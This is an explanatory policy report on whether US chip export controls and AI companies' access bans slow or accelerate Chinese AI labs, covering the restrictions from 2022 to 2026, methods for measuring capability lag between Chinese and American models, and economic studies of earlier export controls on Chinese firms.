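# Do Western Access Restrictions Slow or Speed Chinese AI Labs?

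## The restrictions and what it would mean for Chinese labs to accelerate

Since October 2022, the US government has limited Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 it extended those limits to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. American AI companies have separately closed their models to Chinese users. These are all access restrictions, meaning government rules or company policies that limit which chips, chipmaking tools, computing power or AI models Chinese organisations can buy, rent or use. The US government wants to keep an American lead in AI, and observers disagree about whether the restrictions help. Some think they slow Chinese AI developers. Others think they speed those developers up by pushing them to work harder, get more out of each chip and build substitutes for American supplies.

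### Why AI needs advanced chips

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all of its computation is multiplying grids of numbers. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. Answering a user, called inference, requires the same kind of multiplication for each word of the answer. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs became the standard hardware for both training and inference. The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market.

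A developer's computing power, or "compute", depends on the quality and number of its chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, every 1.43 years. They cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Better chips alone cannot meet that demand, so developers also buy more of them. Memory is a further constraint, because a fast chip sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, and memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The export rules therefore cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, as well as processors.

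China makes AI chips, but too few of them, and none match Nvidia's best. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which campaigns for tighter controls, reported in 2026 that Huawei's leading AI chip is roughly comparable to Nvidia's older H100. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee attributes this weakness to the Dutch government keeping the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China since 2019, and says Chinese plants still cannot make chips of the 5-nanometre generation at scale. A ban on chips can therefore have an effect within months, while a ban on chipmaking tools works over years by limiting what China can make for itself.

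### The Chinese developers

People in the field call AI developers "labs", whether they are start-ups or divisions of larger companies. Three of the seven Chinese labs that matter most here belong to big internet companies. Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

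The other four do little besides AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 (July 2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds models for text, speech and video. Most of the seven release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, whereas closed models can be used only through their developer's service.

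### The restrictions, 2022 to 2026

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules discussed here and decides on licence applications. Its review policy matters as much as its lists, because an application nearly always fails under a "presumption of denial" but may succeed under case-by-case review. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology, and it often refuses these licences.

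| Date | Restriction | Main content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First chip and tool controls | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China; limits on Americans supporting advanced Chinese chip plants | In force, with later amendments |
| October 2023 | First expansion | More chips, tools and countries; licences also for Chinese-headquartered firms operating elsewhere | In force |
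| July 2024 and September 2025 | Company bans | OpenAI blocks access to its programming interface from China; Anthropic bars majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Company policy, not law; no known reversal |
| December 2024 | Second expansion | More tools, high-bandwidth memory, and more foreign-made goods that rely on American technology | In force |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 | Halts sales of a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the 2023 limits | Relaxed from July 2025, when Washington agreed to grant licences |
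| 15 January 2026 | New policy on H200 sales | Case-by-case review, with conditions, for the stronger H200 and lesser chips | In force; Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November |
| June 2026 | Directive on Anthropic's models | Licences before any foreign person may use the company's two most advanced models | Unclear |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on chips rented abroad | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms | In force; existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence |

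The 2022 and 2023 rules remain the base of the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded the original controls and added an ownership test, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does. Exporters came to doubt whether that test still applied after May 2025, when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement stands in full. A further rule would extend controls to the affiliates of companies already on government lists, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for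 Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

The United States has recently loosened its export policy on finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Two of the conditions are that shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers and that an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

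Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then restricted the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. Beijing therefore caused part of China's current H200 shortage, which makes it harder to attribute the shortage's effects to Washington.

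Export controls on a chip do not by themselves stop customers abroad from using it over the internet. According to press reports that the House Select Committee collected, ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. To address such remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when the seller knows that chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760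 H100s. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the rule's effect on them is still to come.

The June 2026 directive restricted models rather than hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Chinese companies probably lost less than most, because Anthropic's terms already barred them.

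### Three meanings of "accelerate"

A claim that restrictions accelerate Chinese AI can be about effort, pace or lag, and people often cite evidence for one as proof of another.

Effort means inputs, such as money, staff, chip projects, and the number of models a lab releases. It is the easiest of the three to show. For example, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment jumped by more than 53 percent in early 2025, while overall chip investment dipped slightly. But a company that has to spend twice as much for the same amount of compute is making more effort without gaining anything. Rising effort is therefore as consistent with a firm being in trouble as with it succeeding.

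Measured by pace, Chinese labs accelerate if their models gain more capability per year than before. They can do this and still fall further behind American labs, for example if they double their rate of progress while American labs triple theirs.

Capability lag measures how far a lab is behind the frontier, which is the best capability any model has reached at a given date. It is the time between the date a leading model first reached a score and the date a later model matched it. Suppose an American model reaches some score in January and a Chinese model matches it in October, a lag of nine months. The American lab reaches the next level the following January, and the Chinese lab matches it that July. The lag has fallen to six months because the Chinese lab took nine months to make an advance that took the American lab twelve. This could happen because the Chinese lab sped up, or because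 the American lab slowed down while the Chinese lab kept the same pace.

### Compared with what?

Even perfect measurements of all three would leave the main question open, because the effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. If the lag that fell from nine months to six would have fallen to three without the restrictions, then they slowed the Chinese labs, even though the labs were catching up. If it would have stayed at nine, the restrictions sped them up. The counterfactual lag can't be observed, and most of the disagreement is about how to estimate it.

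Comparing China before and after October 2022 is a poor way to estimate the effect of the chip export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls, and set off a rush into AI in many countries. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all of China's share of that rush to the controls.

China's drive for self-reliance predates the rules. The House Select Committee dates the policy to the "Made in China 2025" programme of 2015 and the national AI strategy of 2017, and says later five-year plans reaffirmed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, estimates Chinese state support for chips at well over $150 billion from 2014 to 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Some of the money now going into Chinese chips would have gone there without the rules.

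It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's push for self-reliance the restrictions caused, because they also began before 2022. Washington had already cut Huawei off from American technology, and the block on the best chip-printing machines dates from 2019. Beijing is holding back H200 chips that Washington is willing to sell. This may show that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance under any American policy, or that it learned from earlier bans not to rely on American chips.

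The effect also depends on how tight the restrictions are. Chinese labs have worked under partial ones, buying permitted chips, renting others abroad and in some cases using smuggled ones, so their record is weak evidence of how they would fare under tight ones. The answer may also change over time. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the value of the controls to whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. A policy could set Chinese labs back considerably over the first few years but leave them with a stronger chip industry after a decade.

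### The two claims

People who think the restrictions slow Chinese labs point first to the shortage of compute. With fewer and weaker chips, a lab can do only smaller training runs and fewer experiments, and it has less capacity to serve customers. Controls on chipmaking tools keep China from making up the shortfall at home. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller credits six years of controls with a commanding American lead in key parts of the competition, though he is unsure it will last. The House Select Committee accepts that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have made progress with models that need less compute, but it argues that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported tools and memory, chips in foreign data centres and capabilities taken from American models. On this view, the successes of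 Chinese labs reveal gaps in the controls that should be closed.

Those who think the restrictions speed up Chinese labs argue that a shortage of chips pushes engineers to find ways to need fewer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) grants that the controls limit Chinese compute, but attributes DeepSeek's cheap and capable model to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by a model). Chipmakers have also found workarounds. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, without the best chip-printing machines, made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 by printing each complex pattern in several simpler passes on older equipment. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers who might have stayed with Nvidia order from domestic suppliers, whose products improve with the revenue and practice. On this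 view, each new restriction enlarges the protected market for Chinese replacements, and American companies lose both the sales and the influence that came with them.

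## How to measure acceleration from model releases

Model releases are the most public record of how fast Chinese labs progress. Each one has a date and, usually within days, scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Anyone can use the dates and scores to work out a capability lag, meaning how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. The result depends heavily on choices that people make differently, such as which benchmark to use. For example, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was ahead of every American model on one test and at least seven months behind on another.

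### The lag formula and a worked example

Suppose a follower model has score s. Let t(s) be the first date on which a frontier model scored s or higher. On any later date d, the follower's lag is

L(d) = d − t(s)

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) applies this to open-weight models. He takes scores from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale, and defines the frontier as the best closed model that the public can use.

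The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, counted from 1 September.

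The lag grew over those 29 days even though Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse. The date t(s) stays fixed while d moves on, so a lag grows by a day each day until the follower's next release, when it drops. This would happen even if American labs released nothing. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a lab's new models were always 64 days behind on arrival and came out every 120 days, its lag would average 64 + 60 = 124 days. One estimate's release-day lag should not be compared directly with another's daily average.

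The starting date matters too, though less. Raschka counts from the day the weights become public, which puts Kimi K3 at 95 days. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so counting from the launch would reduce the figure by 11 days.

### The main estimates

Most published estimates use an index that combines several benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, meaning how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is then

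score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare two models that have not taken all the same tests. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

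The US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method on individual questions. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April on benchmarks it had fixed in advance. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also give estimates, but only for cybersecurity tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

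| Follower | Frontier | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | Best American model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | Best model | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | Best closed model | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
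| DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity only | Closed models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | Closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best public closed model | 4 November and 3 December 2026 | 64 and 93 days | Raschka |

Epoch's seven-month figure is an average of daily lags. For each day, Epoch measures the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model so far, counting scores within one ECI point as equal. The maximum lag of 14 months comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

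The 2025 estimate of the open-weight lag is 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The 2026 estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The lag is four months by this generous standard, but six if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher.

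Lags are also hard to measure because frontier scores rise in steps, and a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that counting from the model just above makes the lag too short and counting from the one just below makes it too long. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025 falls between OpenAI's o1-mini, which was then 130 days old, and o1, which was 34 days old, so it is defensible to say that R1 was about one month behind or about four. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This uses more of the data but hides sudden changes.

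The scores themselves also contain error. Epoch gives Kimi K3 an ECI of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Using the central estimate, Kimi K3 launched 133 days after the first American model to score at least as high. The lag would be 217 days using the bottom of the interval and 84 days using the top. An apparent change of a month or two in the lag could therefore be due to error in the scores.

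### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because some track open-weight models and others track Chinese models. The leading models in these two groups are now nearly the same, but they were not in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was then statistically level with the best closed model on Epoch's index. It shortened the average open-weight lag but not the Chinese one, which is one reason the open-weight lag is about three months and the Chinese lag about seven.

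The measured lag also depends on which Chinese lab an evaluator picks. CAISI describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index (ECI). By the formula above, Kimi K2.6 lagged by 153 days and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 260. Their scores are less than two points apart, but their lags differ by more than three months because American scores barely moved between August and November 2025. Epoch's table has no models from ByteDance or Tencent, and a strong one from either could shorten the Chinese lag.

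The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. Kimi K3 is a good case because so many people tested it:

- Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked it above both GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI) and Fable 5 (from Anthropic) for front-end coding. On that measure it had no lag.
- On the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.
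- On ECI the same analyst found it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.
- On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity.

These results are all correct, but they differ because Kimi K3 was very good at coding and less good at other things, and some indexes give coding more weight than others. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count. Companies also naturally publish results that favour their strengths, and Moonshot's launch results covered 35 benchmarks, 24 of them for vision or agent tasks and none for cybersecurity.

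CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a developer's choice of benchmarks can affect how far behind its model appears. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as American models from two months before. On CAISI's own set, it was similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. How far it trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also depended on the test. Both models scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, which had become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

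Unpublished questions matter because a lab can train towards public ones, deliberately or not. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, so its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. The same may be true of its estimate of the Chinese lag. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the two are 6.5 points apart on Epoch's index, which is almost six months of recent frontier progress. Distillation may also raise scores on some tests more than on others. But unpublished questions can't fully explain why CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and DeepSeek put it two months behind, because the model also scores just below GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

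All of these figures leave out models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. Counting from internal use would add six weeks to a Chinese lab's lag behind that model. A fair comparison would also count Chinese models from their first internal use, but outsiders rarely know that date. If both sides hold models back for the same length of time, the lag does not change.

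A lag also looks only backwards, at how old the matching American model is. A forward-looking measure would estimate how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projected that the Chinese trend would reach that score around 7 March 2027, 11 months after the model's launch. That is more than twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index, but the projection depends on Chinese labs keeping to their past trend.

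### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, the lag of Chinese models at release has shrunk, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But by 3 December the lag had grown back to 93 days, about the same as Kimi K3's at release. The narrowing during 2026 is therefore a one-month difference between two models from one company, and whether it lasts depends on when the next strong Chinese model is released.

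The Intelligence Index gives stronger evidence that Chinese labs are catching up. scaling01 found that their scores on it have risen faster than American labs' scores since about August to October 2025. The analyst's fitted lines put Chinese labs 2.9 months behind in July 2026 and would cross in late 2027. The same analysis using ECI gave a lag of 6.1 months and no crossing.

Epoch's table of scores allows this check for each release. Six Chinese models set a new Chinese record on ECI between January and mid-August 2026. The lags below are calculated with the formula, counting from the first American model with an equal or higher score.

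| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI | First American model to match it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 236 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

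The first three lags average 183 days and the last three average 148. This drop of about five weeks is much smaller than the error in Kimi K3's lag alone. The lag on ECI does not appear to have grown in the first half of 2026, and may have shrunk a little.

A third reading is that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, rather than narrowing steadily or staying constant. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frontier lab jumps ahead when it finds a new way to make models more useful, and other labs then work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. The article divides the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests each period's models on that period's benchmarks. It finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. If that is right, the size of the gap on a given day reflects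 the stage of the cycle more than it reflects access to chips. The article uses Meta's Llama 2 as the open model for the first period, so the shortening can't be only a Chinese reaction to American controls.

### What a steady lag implies

A steady lag means that the follower has changed its pace as much as the leader has, so both may have sped up or slowed down.

Epoch finds that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year with models that answer directly, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Now suppose that Chinese labs always reach a score exactly seven months after American labs do. The gap in points is the frontier's yearly rise times the lag in years:

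- at the earlier rate, 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points
- at the later rate, 14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points

The lag is the same, but the gap in points has more than doubled. For the lag not to grow, Chinese labs must also have gone from 6 points a year to 14, seven months after the American labs did. Someone could conclude that China is accelerating dramatically by looking only at its scores, or that it is falling behind by looking only at the gap in points.

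A change in the lag can also be converted into points per year. If the lag falls by three months over a year, Chinese labs cover 15 months of American progress in 12 months. If the American frontier advances 14 points a year, Chinese labs gain 17.5 points in that year.

A steady lag since 2023 would mean that Chinese labs' pace of progress increased, but not that restrictions caused the increase. American labs sped up just as much without being cut off, and reasoning models are an obvious cause common to both. The restrictions could still have slowed Chinese labs, which might otherwise have caught up.

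The real lag has not been steady. Its biggest fall was from 14 months in May 2024 to between one and four months in January 2025, but the gap in ECI scores was three points both times. DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.6 in May 2024, against 127.6 for the best American model, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, against 142.7. American scores had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so a three-point gap in early 2024 meant a lag of more than a year. The same gap meant a much shorter lag once American scores were rising quickly. Chinese labs did very well to keep up with that rise, but they did not gain on American labs in points.

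### Tying a change to a restriction

Before attributing a change in the lag to a restriction, analysts should check whether the change departs from the earlier trend, whether similar labs not subject to the restriction changed in the same way, and whether the restriction had time to affect a model.

It is hard to date a change in a trend precisely. Epoch AI looked for one in the world frontier, using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and kept the one that left the smallest errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. (These figures differ from the 6 and 14 above because the data and the dividing line differ.) In 90% of resamples, two lines beat a single line on a standard test that penalises extra complexity, which is reasonably good evidence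 of a break. But the 90% range for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, because only 17 models set a new record. That range includes both the second round of American chip controls and OpenAI's block on China. If a near-doubling of pace can't be dated more closely than 17 months, a smaller change in the Chinese trend will be very hard to attribute to one rule.

ECI provides no trend from before the first controls, which began in October 2022. The regular index starts in January 2023, and even in the version that Epoch extended back to 2021, the earliest Chinese model dates from June 2023. Anyone estimating how those controls changed the lag therefore has to assume what it would have been without them.

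A comparison group deals with causes that affect everybody, such as reasoning models. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that the policy missed from the change in the group that it hit:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (unrestricted after − unrestricted before)

For example, the best Chinese and American scores both rose by 15.1 points between May 2024 and January 2025, so the difference between their gains is zero. Someone comparing only the Chinese scores before and after a restriction would have attributed the whole gain to it. Both dates fall after the first controls, so this shows only that the two groups' best scores rose equally in that period.

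American frontier labs are a poor comparison group because Chinese labs learn from them, so when the American labs speed up, the Chinese labs have more to copy. A better group would be labs with similar money, talent and aims to the Chinese ones, but unrestricted access to chips. There may be no such labs. The French company Mistral can buy any chips it wants, and on Epoch's scores its Medium 3.5 was about 16 months behind the frontier in April 2026. Nvidia makes the chips, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind in June. These cases show that access to chips is not enough to keep a lab near the frontier. But they are weak evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek would do with more chips, since a company that is trying harder to build the best model may also get more out of its chips.

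American open-weight developers look like a closer comparison, but they have the opposite problem. On Raschka's measure, their lag at release grew from 71 days with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days with Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, while the Chinese lag shrank. This doesn't show that losing access to chips helps, because Meta, which made Llama, now keeps its Muse Spark models closed. The American open-weight group therefore lost one of its strongest members for reasons unrelated to export controls.

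Timing is the easiest check, though people often skip it. DeepSeek-V3's training run took 55 days, according to Epoch's notes. Before such a run, a lab has to gather data, settle the design and test it at small scale, and afterwards it has to train the model further and evaluate it. A chip ban therefore has little effect on a model released six weeks later. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 update on 28 May 2025, about six weeks after the US government required export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip.

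A ban on buying chips also lets a lab keep the chips it has, so the harm may not appear until the lab would have opened its next data centre. Service to customers can suffer sooner, because demand may outgrow the existing chips within weeks. Effects can also come before the ban if companies expect it and stockpile chips. The longer one waits for an effect, the more other things happen in the meantime, so passing the timing check makes the other two checks harder to pass.

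It is too early to judge the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips from model releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out two weeks before the rule, and the grace period for existing services has not yet ended. A model that a Chinese lab planned and trained entirely under the rule is unlikely to appear before mid-2027.

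## What earlier export controls did to Chinese firms

The United States restricted exports to Chinese companies long before it restricted AI chips. The older controls are easier to study because economists have years of customs, tax and patent records from before and after them. Economists can also compare companies that a control affected with similar ones that it didn't, which is hard to do for AI labs. Chinese companies that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 later did more research than companies that kept access. Companies that Washington later put on the Entity List shrank, and economists disagree about whether listing made them innovate more or less.

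### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In July 2006 BIS proposed a rule to keep American goods from strengthening China's military. It covered 77 products with both civilian and military uses. After hearing objections, BIS reviewed how useful each product was to a military, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It dropped 18 products, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59, including semiconductors. Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use one of these products for military purposes. Many exporters couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble.

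*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the controlled ones. It uses difference-in-differences on records of about 10,400 companies from 2000 to 2013. It also accounts for anything that affected all companies in the same county in the same year, and allows companies with different growth and research records before 2007 to develop differently afterwards.

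The rule cut trade sharply. Compared with the other group, importers of controlled products bought 89.5% less of them from the United States. They made up part of the loss in other countries, but their purchases of these products from the whole world still fell by 55.4%. Meanwhile their research and development (R&D) grew:

| Outcome for importers of controlled products | Change relative to the comparison group |
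|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Patents rose in unrelated fields too, so these companies were doing more than copying the goods they had lost access to. Private companies accounted for most of the increase. Companies that had done no R&D before 2007 raised theirs about as much as companies that had, which suggests a firm didn't need an existing research department to respond.

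Liu and colleagues also studied these importers' Chinese suppliers, comparing 1,321 in industries that make the controlled products with 677 in industries that make the dropped ones. After the rule, the first group's patent applications related to controlled products rose by 361%, the largest effect in the study. But the increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier per year, from a base of about 0.02.

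Another problem with the supplier result is that the tax invoices identifying who sold to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. They would include companies that moved into controlled goods because of the rule and won these importers as customers, but might miss companies that tried and failed. The 361% may therefore partly reflect which suppliers succeeded.

Patents related to the controlled products are the only research outcome that rose significantly in every version of the analysis by Liu and colleagues. When they matched each affected importer with one of similar size, growth and research history, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. When they instead used a weighted comparison group built from companies with complete records, R&D spending rose significantly but total patents did not. Patents that the Chinese authorities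 later granted also rose. Since Chinese law bars patents on technology that is already public, copied foreign inventions probably don't explain the increase.

The comparison group is another source of doubt, because BIS did not drop the 18 products at random and the two groups come from somewhat different industries. Electrical machinery and parts are the largest category of controlled products, while the dropped ones are mostly other machinery and optical or surgical instruments. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) note in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that makers of telecommunications equipment and computers filed more invention patents than other industries during China's patent boom of 2007 to 2011, so the boom could explain some of the increase after the rule. However, the two groups' patenting did not diverge before 2007, and the matched comparison, which accounted for industry, still showed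 more patents. The 2007 rule probably raised patenting, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts sales to named companies, usually of everything that American export rules cover, whereas the 2007 rule restricted particular products for any Chinese company. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that until 2018 Washington never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year, but since then it has added about 140 a year on average.

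In a study for MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, Albertson and colleagues compared Chinese companies on the list with Chinese companies that were not. Of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, 149 had enough financial records to analyse. The study used data from 2012 to 2024 and adjusted for differences between the groups. After listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020.

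Export controls restrict what a company can buy, so the large fall in sales is surprising. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw the listing as a risk, or that the companies couldn't make enough to fill their orders. Measures of solvency did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence that sanctioned companies survive, because the study included only companies that kept reporting for at least three years. Any that closed sooner are missing, so the average harm may be larger than estimated.

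*Technological Decoupling*, a 2024 World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, used patents to measure how sanctions affected Chinese companies' research. It identified 182 sanctioned Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database. For its main estimate, it matched each company first sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with an unsanctioned company in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Sanctions reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when the paper gave more weight to patents that later patents cited more often than others of the same year and field.

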